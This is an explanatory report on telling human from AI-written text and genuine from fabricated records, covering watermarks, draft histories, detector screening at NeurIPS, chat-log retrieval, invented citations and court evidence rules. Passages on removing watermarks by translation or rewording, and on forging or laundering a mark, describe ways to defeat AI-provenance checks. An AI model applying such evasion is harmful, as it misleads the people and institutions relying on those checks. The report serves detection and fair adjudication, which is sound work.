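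Signed metadata can also mislead. A camera that signs its pictures would put a valid signature on a photograph of a forged letter, but the signature would prove only that the camera took the picture. Nemecek and colleagues add that after someone edits a file, its signed metadata may contradict the watermark in its text.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect the output as AI-generated. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). That grace period has now ended.

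According to Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri's *Watermarking* (2026), the Act requires marking only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The details are in a voluntary code, announced on 10 June in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). About 190 organisations have signed it. Under the code, they also provide ways of detecting their marks. The code exempts texts of fewer than 200 tokens from marking, according to United Nations University, so a fake reference of two or three sentences could lack a watermark even if its writer used a compliant service.

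People who publish AI content have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that text is exempt if a person has properly reviewed it and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, pointed out that, oddly, a newspaper can print a wholly AI-written article without a label after an editor has reviewed it, while Claude may mark an e-mail that it only proofread, although the Act exempts proofreading. Anthropic replied the next day, in effect, that light proofreading involves so few of the model's own words that the mark would often be undetectable.

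California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, does not cover text. According to CEPA, a policy institute, it requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed information about origin in AI-generated images, video and audio. No U.S. federal law requires watermarks on AI content. An American school or court can therefore expect marks on some images, but has no legal reason to expect them in an essay or a letter.

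### Comparison with ink

A valid watermark is strong evidence that a text came from an AI model, because hardly any text by an unaided person would have 130 words in 200 on the watermark's green list. The anatase in the Vinland Map's ink was similarly strong evidence of a modern origin. A missing watermark shows little, as does an ink test that finds nothing modern.

A positive watermark result is stronger evidence than a negative one. For 200-token passages, OpenAI reports a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 80 per cent. A positive result is therefore 80 times as likely for marked text as for unmarked text, while a negative result is only about five times as likely for unmarked text as for marked text. If somebody has changed a quarter of the words, those ratios fall to about 17 and 1.2. A negative result is even weaker evidence if the writer might have used a model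 without a watermark.

A watermark, like an anachronistic pigment, can have an innocent explanation, most obviously translation or editing. If a Portuguese researcher writes an article herself and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the whole translation carries the mark. Anthropic says the check cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Nobody has published reliable error rates for such mixed texts, and the usual 1 per cent error rate covers only texts with no watermark.

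Any laboratory with the right instrument could look for anatase in the Vinland Map's ink, but an AI company adds its watermark on purpose and holds the key needed to detect it. A writer who disputes the result cannot take the text to a second laboratory and has to rely on the company whose checker flagged it. When Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September, no company had disclosed how it calibrated its checker for real use.

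People can also remove watermarks. Light editing usually leaves some of the signal, but translation or thorough rewording can destroy it. Delbianco and colleagues accept that no strong watermark can withstand a determined person who keeps adapting the text. But some removal methods may do nothing. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, more than 10,000 GitHub users had starred a tool that supposedly removed Claude's watermark, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

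A falsely imposed watermark is the more worrying possibility for anyone accused of using AI. Someone who learned enough about a company's pattern could write text that appears to come from its model, which is why a study for the European Commission (2026) judges marking methods partly by how difficult the mark is to "learn and forge". An easier way to discredit a genuine statement, which requires no knowledge of the key, is to have a model reword it and circulate the new version, which will carry a real watermark. A check would correctly detect the watermark in the copy but prove nothing about the original, so an investigator has to establish first that the text under test is the one the accused person sent.

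Some researchers have designed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the AI company can add. This would let an accused writer commission an independent test, much as the owner of a disputed map can. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to at least give accredited outsiders access to a checker that reports its score, and to let people dispute an attribution with someone other than the company that made it.

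## Asking for the record of how a text was written

Usually only the company behind a model can check for its watermark, and a lot of AI text has none. But someone who writes with AI often leaves records of how the text was written, such as a chat saved in an account or an edit history in which ten paragraphs appear at once. Most of these records are easy to lose, and some are easy to fake.

### Which records exist

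| Record | Who can obtain it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and version history | The writer, anyone with editing rights, and sometimes the employer or university that runs the account | Until someone deletes the file or the account; a copy of the document normally starts with an empty history |
| File metadata, such as the creation date and total editing time | Anyone who has the original file | As long as the file, but pasting the text into a new document loses it |
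| Keystroke recordings | The writer and the maker of the recording software | They exist only if the writer switched the software on before starting |
| Chat logs | The user, the AI company, and police or courts with a legal order | Until the user deletes the chat, and then for as long as the company keeps deleted data |

Online word processors such as Google Docs repeatedly save a document's state as the writer works. An investigator can replay the changes and see whether an essay was written sentence by sentence or added in large blocks. A large block may have an innocent explanation, since many people draft in one program and paste into another.

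A Microsoft Word file stores an author's name, the dates it was created and last changed, and the total editing time. That total can include time when the file was open but nobody was typing. Anyone with a little technical skill can alter all of these entries.

### Metadata in two literary disputes

Two literary disputes in October 2026 depended on such records and had opposite outcomes. In one, the Caine Prize case, Pangram had flagged nearly all of the winning story, Simbarashe Kundizeza's "The Blue Fighter". Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, reported Kundizeza's reply that he had based the story on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse, and that AI is biased against African writers.

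On 11 November the trustees confirmed the award. According to The Caine Prize, an independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of four Word drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The author and The Shallow Tales Review, which first published the story, supplied documents about its development from April to June 2025, when Kundizeza was also in touch with the poet who inspired it. The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine, and found no evidence that AI had produced the story.

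The hours are the weakest part of this evidence, because retyping a chatbot's story also takes time. Messages to a poet and an editor are stronger evidence, because the recipients have copies that the author can't change. It would help most to know whether the passages Pangram flagged developed gradually across drafts, but the prize's statement doesn't describe the drafts or explain the detector's result. Pangram very rarely flags human prose of that length, though nobody seems to have measured its error rate on Zimbabwean fiction.

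The other dispute concerned *C'était ça ou mourir*, a first novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien that had been longlisted for France's Prix Goncourt. In September an anonymous social media account posted Pangram results for excerpts from it. Orélien said that he began the book in 2017, finished a draft of more than 300 pages in 2019 and used no AI to write it. *Quebec publishing house stands by author amid AI allegations* (Glorieux, 2026) reports that his publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, at first kept the novel on sale but said it could not independently verify the manuscript's history before 12 September 2025, the day it received the text.

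Boréal helped Orélien look for evidence, but by 17 October he had given up trying to document the novel's origins, according to *Allégations d'IA* (Glorieux, 2026). Four days later Boréal dropped him, saying that the metadata of some documents indicated he had used AI while writing the book, according to *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026).

Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*, points out that the traces do not yet establish what the AI did. A program named in a file's properties could have written a chapter or corrected the spelling. To tell which, an investigator would need to compare the text before and after that file.

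Orélien's 2019 draft could have been excellent evidence. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and no program available to ordinary writers before then could produce a publishable novel. If he had e-mailed the draft to a friend in 2019, the friend's copy would have shown which passages were older than any such tool.

### Drafts that prove less than writers hope

*Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing About Authors' AI Use* (Friedman, 2026) describes a romance novelist whose agent dropped her in November 2026. A British publisher had run her manuscript through Pangram and become suspicious. She produced 11 drafts, character notes and plot plans, but they did not help her.

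Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, thinks notes and drafts can't settle who wrote a text, because writers also need them to get good work out of a model. A novelist who is stuck can upload every note and draft to Claude, then ask it to fix a plot hole in chapter four and improve the pacing. The drafts would be authentic, but the model might still have written most of the finished prose.

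She is right about notes and plans, which show only that the writer had ideas. A full set of drafts can show more if somebody compares them closely. Pangram flags individual passages as possibly AI-generated, so an editor could look up each one in the earlier drafts. If a flagged page developed over several drafts, with false starts and crossed-out sentences, the writer's account becomes much more believable. If the page first appeared, already complete, in the ninth draft, the editor can ask the writer how it came about.

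Several companies now sell software that records a writer's typing or the changes made to a document. 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in WIRED, names Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera. Some of these products add a cryptographic fingerprint and a timestamp, which can show that a text existed at a given time.

These recordings don't show where the words came from. Max Spero of Pangram objects that a person can type out AI text word for word or have a program imitate human typing. He sells a competing method, but his objection is plainly correct. The recordings can also be incomplete when honest writers move between documents or dictate ideas into their phones.

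### The NeurIPS position papers

In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS asked more than a hundred groups of authors for version histories. Its position paper track is for papers that argue for a point of view. The rules for that track allowed authors to use AI in their research, but people had to write the paper itself, with AI limited to copy-editing or similar minor work. Authors also had to declare how they had used AI.

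The track's chairs ran about 970 submissions through Pangram, according to the NeurIPS blog (2026). Pangram divided each paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flagged any with an estimated probability of AI-generated text above 75 per cent. A paper's score was the percentage of its passages flagged, so a score of 100 meant that Pangram had flagged every passage, not that AI had written every word.

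The chairs found that 28.2 per cent of the papers scored 100. This surprised them, so they ran Pangram on papers from other years and venues, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers.

| Papers | Number | Scored 50 or more | Scored 90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
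| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% |

The 159 FAccT papers from 2022 are the control set because they predate ChatGPT. None scored 50 or more, which makes frequent false alarms very unlikely but cannot rule out occasional ones. If Pangram wrongly gave one human paper in 100 a score of 50 or more, it would still have about a one in five chance of a clean result on 159 papers. A 1% error rate would produce about ten false scores in a batch of 970 papers. The chairs cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below one in 1,000, which would mean about one false score at most.

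Scoring long passages can also overstate how much AI was used, since a few AI-generated sentences may be enough for Pangram to flag all 300 words. The chairs therefore scored the papers again in passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90 or more fell from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent, and the share scoring 100 fell from 28.2 to 2.2 per cent.

Removing exaggeration explains only part of that fall, because Pangram also missed more AI text when the passages were shorter. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, and all ten scored 100 with the longer passages. With 100-word passages they averaged 91, and three scored below 90. With passages of about 50 words they averaged 62. The chairs chose the 100-word passages as a compromise.

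They next tested which uses of AI Pangram would flag. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 edit, rewrite or replace it in different ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages when the rules allowed the use, but it flagged the clearly forbidden uses, such as having the model write a passage from a one-sentence plan. It never flagged a passage when the model wrote only the last 20 per cent or less.

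### Who lost their place

The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4 per cent of the total, without review and without an ordinary right of appeal. They fell into these groups:

- 77 papers scored 90 or more.
- 79 scored 80 or more and had an additional ground for suspicion. Either an author had submitted several single-author papers, at least one of them with a score that high, or an author had another rejected submission.
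- 22 scored 50 or more, although their authors had declared that they did not use AI or had made no declaration.

Another 123 papers scored between 80 and 90 with no such additional ground. Their authors had until 15 June to show that they had followed the rules. They had to link to an online version of the paper with its history, and identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the one they submitted. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work afterwards. The chairs wrote their account before the deadline, so it does not include how many appeals succeeded.

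The ten-passage tests are weak support for these decisions. If Pangram flagged one in five passages after a permitted kind of edit, it would still flag none of ten about 11 per cent of the time. The chairs also tested edits by only one model, while authors could have used any. Karr and colleagues' results were less reassuring, since Pangram flagged most of their older abstracts once a model had improved the prose. Karr and colleagues may have let the model rewrite more than the chairs did, but some authors probably considered that kind of help copy-editing.

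Under the rule about declarations, a paper that scored 60 could stay in if its authors admitted to using AI, but the chairs rejected it, with no ordinary appeal, if Pangram was wrong and its authors had truthfully said they used none. That is an odd effect, though such cases must be rare, given the FAccT result. The second group of rejections, which relied on another rejected paper by the same author, is harder to defend, because that paper is evidence about the author's habits and not about the text in question.

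The appeal suited authors who had used AI and kept good records of it. An author who had used none would have no versions from before and after its use, though the chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence. Their published submission policy also did not tell authors to keep a version history, so an author who wrote the paper offline and saved over the same file each day had broken no rule but had no earlier versions to send.

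The chairs defend the demand by pointing to the burden on reviewers, who are volunteers and have to check arguments in AI-written papers that the authors may not have checked themselves. The chairs think that authors who use AI heavily should do the work of documenting it, and they expect such records to become standard. The demand is fair to authors who know about it before they start writing.

### What the AI company holds

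An AI company could also store every answer its models write and compare a disputed text with them. It would convert the text and each answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A close match would suggest that the text came from one of its models. Replacing words defeats many watermarks but keeps most of a text's meaning, so a reworded text may still match.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They stored 15 million machine-written texts and used another program to paraphrase some of them. Searching the store still found between 80 and 97 per cent of the paraphrased texts, while wrongly matching 1 per cent of human texts. A real service would have to search far more. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so 15 million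 answers is less than ten minutes' output. A larger store also contains more texts that resemble a given human essay by chance.

A match can also have an innocent cause. If a student pastes in her own essay and asks for a spelling check, the company will have a stored answer that is almost identical to it. The investigator needs the whole conversation, including the student's messages, to see who wrote the text first.

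To offer such searches, a company would have to keep its users' conversations, many of them about their health, work or families. Users can also delete their chats, and in 2025 OpenAI's stated practice was to erase them within 30 days, so a teacher who becomes suspicious at the end of term may be too late. Each company holds only its own records. Someone who runs a downloadable model at home leaves no record with any company, although a forensic examiner might find the model or its saved chats on the computer.

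Courts can override some of these limits. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. OpenAI said its duty to keep new chats under the order ended that September.

Police have also used a text to look for its author. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known American warrant for an OpenAI user's data. An undercover agent had been talking online with the suspected administrator of a child abuse site, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts. Investigators then asked OpenAI for the account behind those prompts. A teacher with a suspicious essay has a similar aim but no power to demand a search, and will usually have to ask the student to show the chats, which lets the student leave out a second account.

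### How these records compare with a find-spot

A chat log on a company's server resembles an excavation record because software writes it during the conversation, before any accusation, and the user can delete it but not rewrite it. If the log contains the disputed essay and the prompt that produced it, there is little doubt that the AI wrote the essay.

The version history of an online document is also recorded on someone else's server as the work goes on, but it covers only what happened in the document. It is far easier to fake than an excavation, because a student only has to retype a chatbot's essay into the document. At 40 words a minute, a 2,000-word essay takes 50 minutes. A smooth history with no revisions would look suspicious, but a careful cheat can add a few.

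A folder of drafts that an accused writer sends in resembles the papers that Walter Fritz gave Karen King for the Jesus's Wife fragment. It may be honest, but the person who chose its contents stands to gain from it. An investigator should ask for the original files or access to the account, because a screenshot leaves out as much as Fritz's photocopies did. The investigator should then look for someone else who received a draft at the time. Boréal could vouch for Orélien's text only from the day it arrived, as a museum can vouch for a papyrus only from the day it acquired it.

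### When an honest writer kept nothing

Accused writers increasingly have to prove their innocence. The crime novelist Jerry Falade's agents withdrew his book, for which a publisher had reportedly offered two million dollars or more, because they could no longer establish how he had written it. He denies using AI and says that nobody asked him anything. Illingworth (2026) concludes in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* that everyone who writes should keep an audit trail. Friedman advises writers against making a special effort to create one because she doubts it will convince anybody. According to 凤凰网, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, opposes requiring writers to prove that they wrote their own work.

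A missing draft history is weak evidence of cheating if nobody had asked for one, because many honest people save over a single file or write by hand and throw the pages away. It is stronger evidence if a teacher told the class in advance to write in a shared document and one student handed in a file with no history. An institution that wants these records should therefore announce the requirement before the work begins, and until it does, it should bear the burden of proof.

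An investigator without records can still question the writer. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅* (2026) describes an experiment by Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In August 2026 he picked ten papers that he would otherwise have rejected without review and invited their authors to talk. One author withdrew the paper, another was too busy, and a third made an appointment but missed it. For the other seven papers, Shah met the authors and asked what problem they were studying, what their symbols meant and why they had made their choices. For three of these papers, the authors could not answer even the basic questions. He rejected all ten.

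Such a conversation tests whether people understand what they submitted, which for a scientific journal may matter more than who typed it. It works less well for a novel, because an author can know the plot thoroughly and still have had a model write the sentences. Shah also spoke only to authors whose papers he already thought poor, so he cannot tell how often honest authors would fail because of nerves, or because a colleague had written the section they were asked about.

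## Checking records and citations that AI may have fabricated

Drafts and chat logs help when people dispute who wrote a text, but a dispute over an invoice, a certificate or a reference to an archive is usually about whether what it records is real. A made-up record is much like the papers Walter Fritz gave Karen King, which described a history of the Jesus's Wife fragment that nobody could confirm.

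### False papers for art

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that fraudsters were using AI to make false papers for works of art, according to ArtDependence's *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real* (2025). Wilkins's *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art* reports that Olivia Eccleston, a fine art broker at the insurance firm Marsh, said chatbots were helping fraudsters forge sales invoices, valuations, provenance documents and certificates of authenticity.

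One insurance adjuster received dozens of convincing certificates with a claim for a collection of paintings. Accounts differ on how the adjuster detected the forgery. Wilkins mentions clues in the metadata, while ForkLog's *AI Utilised for Forging Art Documentation* reports that the description was identical for every work. If so, the adjuster could find the repetition only by comparing the certificates with one another.

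Wilkins adds that the adjuster concluded the whole collection was fake. False certificates alone would not justify that conclusion. The papyri from the Egypt Exploration Society were genuine, even though their seller had allegedly lied about owning them.

Some art owners asked a chatbot to look for their painting in reference databases and believed the history it invented, so they had no intention of deceiving anyone. An analyst at the art research firm Flynn and Giovani said that a chatbot "has to come up with an answer".

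People forged archival records long before chatbots. Kastenhofer's *The logic of archival authenticity* describes how John Drewe sold paintings that John Myatt had forged between 1986 and 1996. Drewe wrote false invoices and letters on paper and in ink of the right period, then slipped them into the archives of the Tate Gallery and the Victoria and Albert Museum. Police arrested him after his ex-wife reported him. A language model could have drafted his letters in seconds, but he would still have had to get them into the archives.

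### Requests for records that never existed

Archives now receive enquiries about documents that chatbots have made up. The International Committee of the Red Cross tells users of its archive in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15 per cent of its e-mailed reference questions. Sarah Falls, who works there, said that her staff find it much harder to prove that a unique record does not exist than to check a published work.

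A published article is recorded in many places, such as the journal's website, library catalogues and other people's bibliographies. But a letter in an archive may not be recorded anywhere, because archivists seldom have time to list every item they hold.

Suppose a search finds 98 of every 100 genuine articles but only 30 of every 100 genuine archival letters, and never finds an invented one. A failed search is then 50 times as likely for an invented article as for a genuine one (100 per cent against 2 per cent), but only about 1.4 times as likely for an invented letter as for a genuine one (100 per cent against 70 per cent). These figures are hypothetical, but they show why an archivist should be slower than a librarian to declare a reference false after a failed search.

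Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, told the radio station WCMU (2026) that she cannot prove a reference is invented, but she can say that it is missing from the places where she would expect to find a real article. The ICRC lists innocent explanations for a failed search, such as an incomplete citation or a document held by another institution.

### The order of the checks

An investigator with a suspicious record should begin with outside sources and leave the wording until last:

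1. Ask the supposed issuer. Find its telephone number independently, because a forger can print his own on the letterhead. Ask for the issuer's copy of the document, since a clerk who only glances at a familiar form may say it looks fine.
2. Look up the reference number in the issuer's register and compare the whole entry. A forger can copy a real invoice number from another sale.
3. Test the names, dates, addresses and forms against the period. The company must have had that name on that date, and the person who signed must have worked there.
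4. Examine the file or the paper. Ask for the original file, which may still have a creation date or signed metadata that a screenshot would lack.
5. Consider the wording.

The first three checks do not depend on how convincing the document looks, so they work as well against a new AI model as against an old one. Appearance is becoming less useful for judging whether a document is genuine. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) points out that banks accept pictures of cheques, employers accept pictures of receipts, and insurers pay claims on pictures of damage. Google's Gemini 3 and similar models can fabricate photorealistic versions of these pictures.

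Wording is the last thing to check because an invoice has too few words for a detector to judge reliably, and a genuine letter may also be AI-written.

The issuer's answer can be wrong too. Its clerk may have lost the record or taken part in the fraud, and Drewe's victims could have found his forged invoices in a respectable archive. The investigator should then look for a third party's record, such as the delivery company's.

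### When the record is on paper

Physical tests become useful again when the disputed item is a sheet of paper. Under a microscope, an examiner can see how the text was produced, because typewriter keys dent the sheet, inkjet ink soaks into the fibres, and laser printers melt toner onto the surface. A letter dated 1935 but printed in laser toner is either a forgery or a later copy. The paper can also be too new for the date. Around 1950 manufacturers began adding brighteners that glow under ultraviolet light, so a sheet that glows is unlikely to date from 1935.

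Kastenhofer describes wartime papers in Britain's National Archives that were forged to show that the British government had Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, killed. Suspicion began when a historian who had worked on the same records could not remember anything about an assassination. Forensic examiners then found that neither the paper nor the typeface was from the period.

A clean laboratory result on old paper proves no more than one on old papyrus, because forgers can cut blank leaves from old ledgers. Drewe took care over both paper and ink. Laboratory tests are even less useful for a recent invoice, since the forger and the real supplier may use the same printer and paper.

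Handwriting can still help if someone has signed the document by hand. The examiner needs comparison signatures from a source the presenter does not control. The notarised documents with Hans-Ulrich Laukamp's signature would have been such a source. A microscope can also help show whether a signature was printed from a scan, because a printed signature has no pen strokes.

An altered document may differ from the original in a single detail. In 2011 an archivist at the National Archives in Washington noticed that the 5 in the date on a pardon signed by Abraham Lincoln was darker than the other digits. Somebody had changed 1864 to 1865, so the pardon appeared to have been signed on the day John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln, which made it far more interesting. The archive had displayed it with the false date.

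### Invented citations

Among fabricated records, scholars have the most data on citations of works that do not exist. A language model can write a plausible reference the way it writes any other sentence, without looking anything up.

In January 2026 GPTZero, the company that makes the detector of the same name, reported more than 100 invented citations in papers that NeurIPS had accepted for 2025. It found them in at least 53 of the more than 4,000 papers it checked, according to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. Some citations combined titles and author names from several real papers. Others changed a real reference slightly, for example by expanding an author's initial into the wrong first name. A few listed "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" as authors.

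An invented citation can be as specific a clue as the line breaks that tied the John fragment to a printed edition, and outsiders can check it just as easily. GPTZero co-founder Alex Cui said adding five non-existent authors to a real paper is a mistake "no human would reasonably make".

People do make many smaller mistakes, however. They misremember titles and copy faulty references from one another's bibliographies, and some invented sources before AI tools were available. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education, began with 464 suspect references. After conservative checking by hand, which may have missed some fabrications, only 30 of them, or about 6 per cent, counted as fabricated.

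Automatic checking needs the same caution. GPTZero says its citation checker is more than 99 per cent accurate. If the 4,000 NeurIPS papers had 40 references each, a 1 per cent error rate would produce up to 1,600 false flags, far more than the hundred or so fabricated citations it found. GPTZero had staff verify every flag, and this calculation suggests that step was essential.

Fabricated citations are still rare, but they are increasing quickly. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in The Lancet by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated references among 125.6 million in about 2.5 million papers, or about one in 31,000. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise in three years, so AI probably accounts for most of it. *HalluCitation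 Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with an invented citation at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

### What a careless trace proves

An invented citation suggests that someone used AI carelessly, but it does not show who wrote the rest of the text. The NeurIPS board told GPTZero that an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. GPTZero said about half of the 53 papers were probably AI-generated or written with heavy use of AI, so the rest may not have been.

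*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that papers with more AI-like wording contain more non-existent references. An invented citation therefore makes it more likely that AI wrote the prose, but doesn't prove it. The John fragment's line breaks were stronger evidence because all seventeen matched the edition and so covered the whole text, while a false reference covers only one entry in a bibliography.

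Chatbot phrases that a writer forgot to delete are also limited as evidence. In 2024 readers noticed that a battery study in the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Hardly anyone would write that sentence by hand at the start of a paper, so it is strong evidence that a chatbot produced the passage that follows. It is weak evidence about the experiments or the later pages. One co-author might have pasted it in without telling the others.

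A writer can remove these traces by rereading the text and checking each reference, so their absence proves little.

A disputed letter can be genuine even if it contains an invented reference. A landlord who has a chatbot draft an eviction notice may sign and send it without noticing that it cites a housing regulation that doesn't exist. The notice is still genuine because the landlord issued it, though it may have no legal force.

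### Evidence rules in American courts

US federal courts still apply authentication rules that predate generative AI. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Testimony from a witness who recognises the item usually meets this standard. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents an article criticising the unstated assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough.

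The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has spent three years on the problem and drafted two rules. Neither was in force in early December 2026.

| Draft | What it covers | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 707 | The output of an AI system that a party offers without an expert witness, such as a facial recognition match | Proof that the output is reliable, ordinarily from an expert |
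| Rule 901(c) | An item that the opposing party says generative AI fabricated, including text | Evidence of fabrication from the challenger; if there is enough, the party offering the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic |

The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it revised the draft and decided not to publish it again until it had heard from technical experts. The new version would probably apply to an AI-text detector, because its definition of artificial intelligence includes systems that make predictions. Under the draft note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the other side can examine it. A party relying on a printed score from a free website would struggle to meet those conditions.

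Rule 901(c) is only a working draft. It would suit a dispute over an invoice well. A defendant could obtain a statement from the supposed supplier that its books contain no such sale, and the claimant would then have to persuade the judge that the invoice is authentic. Someone challenging a recording of a private conversation has no comparable third party to ask, and might be unable to produce the initial evidence of fabrication even if the recording is fake.

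*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed listing eight facts that could support a challenge. They include inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in custody and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa counts at most two that someone could see or hear in the item itself, which is consistent with the order of checks above. Another of the eight is that the party offering the item is known to use generative AI, which is weak evidence because so many honest people use it.

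The committee has hesitated because it knows of few cases. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026, only 15 reported that a litigant had challenged an item as a deepfake. The question covered only photographs, video and audio, so the count excludes disputed letters and invoices. It also excludes fabrications that nobody noticed.

One judge's answer described a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a person was indicted based on it. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication was revealed in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

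On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from a panel that included staff of OpenAI and Meta. Shira Anderson of OpenAI did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images, though her prediction did not cover text. By early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Courts also face people who call genuine evidence fake, and lawyers call the advantage these people gain the "liar's dividend". Most federal judges already give little weight to a bare claim of fabrication, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. In 2019 an American appeals court agreed that a defendant could not demonstrate in court how easily someone can fake a text message, because he had not connected the demonstration to his own case.

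Canadian judges have taken a similar line. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2025 Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, in which the defence claimed that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. The court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected the claim because no evidence supported it.

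## Weighing the evidence before accusing anyone

The Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist but still wanted evidence about the footage in front of it. Anyone about to accuse a dealer of forgery or a student of cheating has to consider how common fakes are among similar items and how strongly the evidence suggests that this item is fake.

### Turning a test result into a probability

Statisticians combine the two by multiplying. They write the starting probability as odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Then:

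odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that half the scraps of scripture on the antiquities market are genuine, so the odds for any one of them are 1 to 1. A buyer has one tested, and its papyrus and ink pass. If a genuine piece is 1.2 times as likely to pass as a forgery on old papyrus, the odds rise to 1.2 to 1, and the probability that the scrap is genuine rises only from 50 to about 55 per cent.

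Now suppose a microscope reveals ink running over a torn edge, and that this occurs on 30 of every 100 forgeries but only one in 1,000 genuine pieces. The feature is 300 times as common on forgeries, so even odds of forgery become 300 to 1. All these values are assumed, but the conclusion would be much the same if the true ratio were 100 or 500.

Some of the figures have been measured for AI-text detectors. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram labeled every human passage as human. It also labeled about a tenth of the AI imitations of particular writers as human. A "human" verdict was therefore about 10 times as likely for a human passage as for an imitation. The ratio was 4 for scientific prose, and lowest, at about 2, for Gemini's scientific imitations.

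If an editor thinks a scientist is equally likely to have written a paper herself or had a model imitate her style, a "human" verdict should therefore still leave a one in five chance of imitation. The chance is about one in three if the editor knows that the scientist uses Gemini. The same verdict is much stronger evidence against plain AI prose. Pangram missed none of 297 such passages, so it is probably at least 100 times as likely to give a "human" verdict to human writing as to plain AI prose.

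### How common the fakes are

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, AI wrote 100 of them, and the university's detector catches 90 of those. The share of accusations that are correct depends on how many of the other 900 essays the detector flags.

| False positive rate | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1 | 99% |
| 1% | 9 | 91% |
| 4.5% | about 41 | 69% |
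| 28.5% | about 257 | 26% |

The first two rates are in the range testers report for good commercial products on ordinary prose. The other two are the free Pangram detector's rates on old web pages.

The result also depends on how many students cheat. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays and the detector caught 9, a false positive rate of 1 per cent would add about 10 false flags, and more than half the accusations would be wrong.

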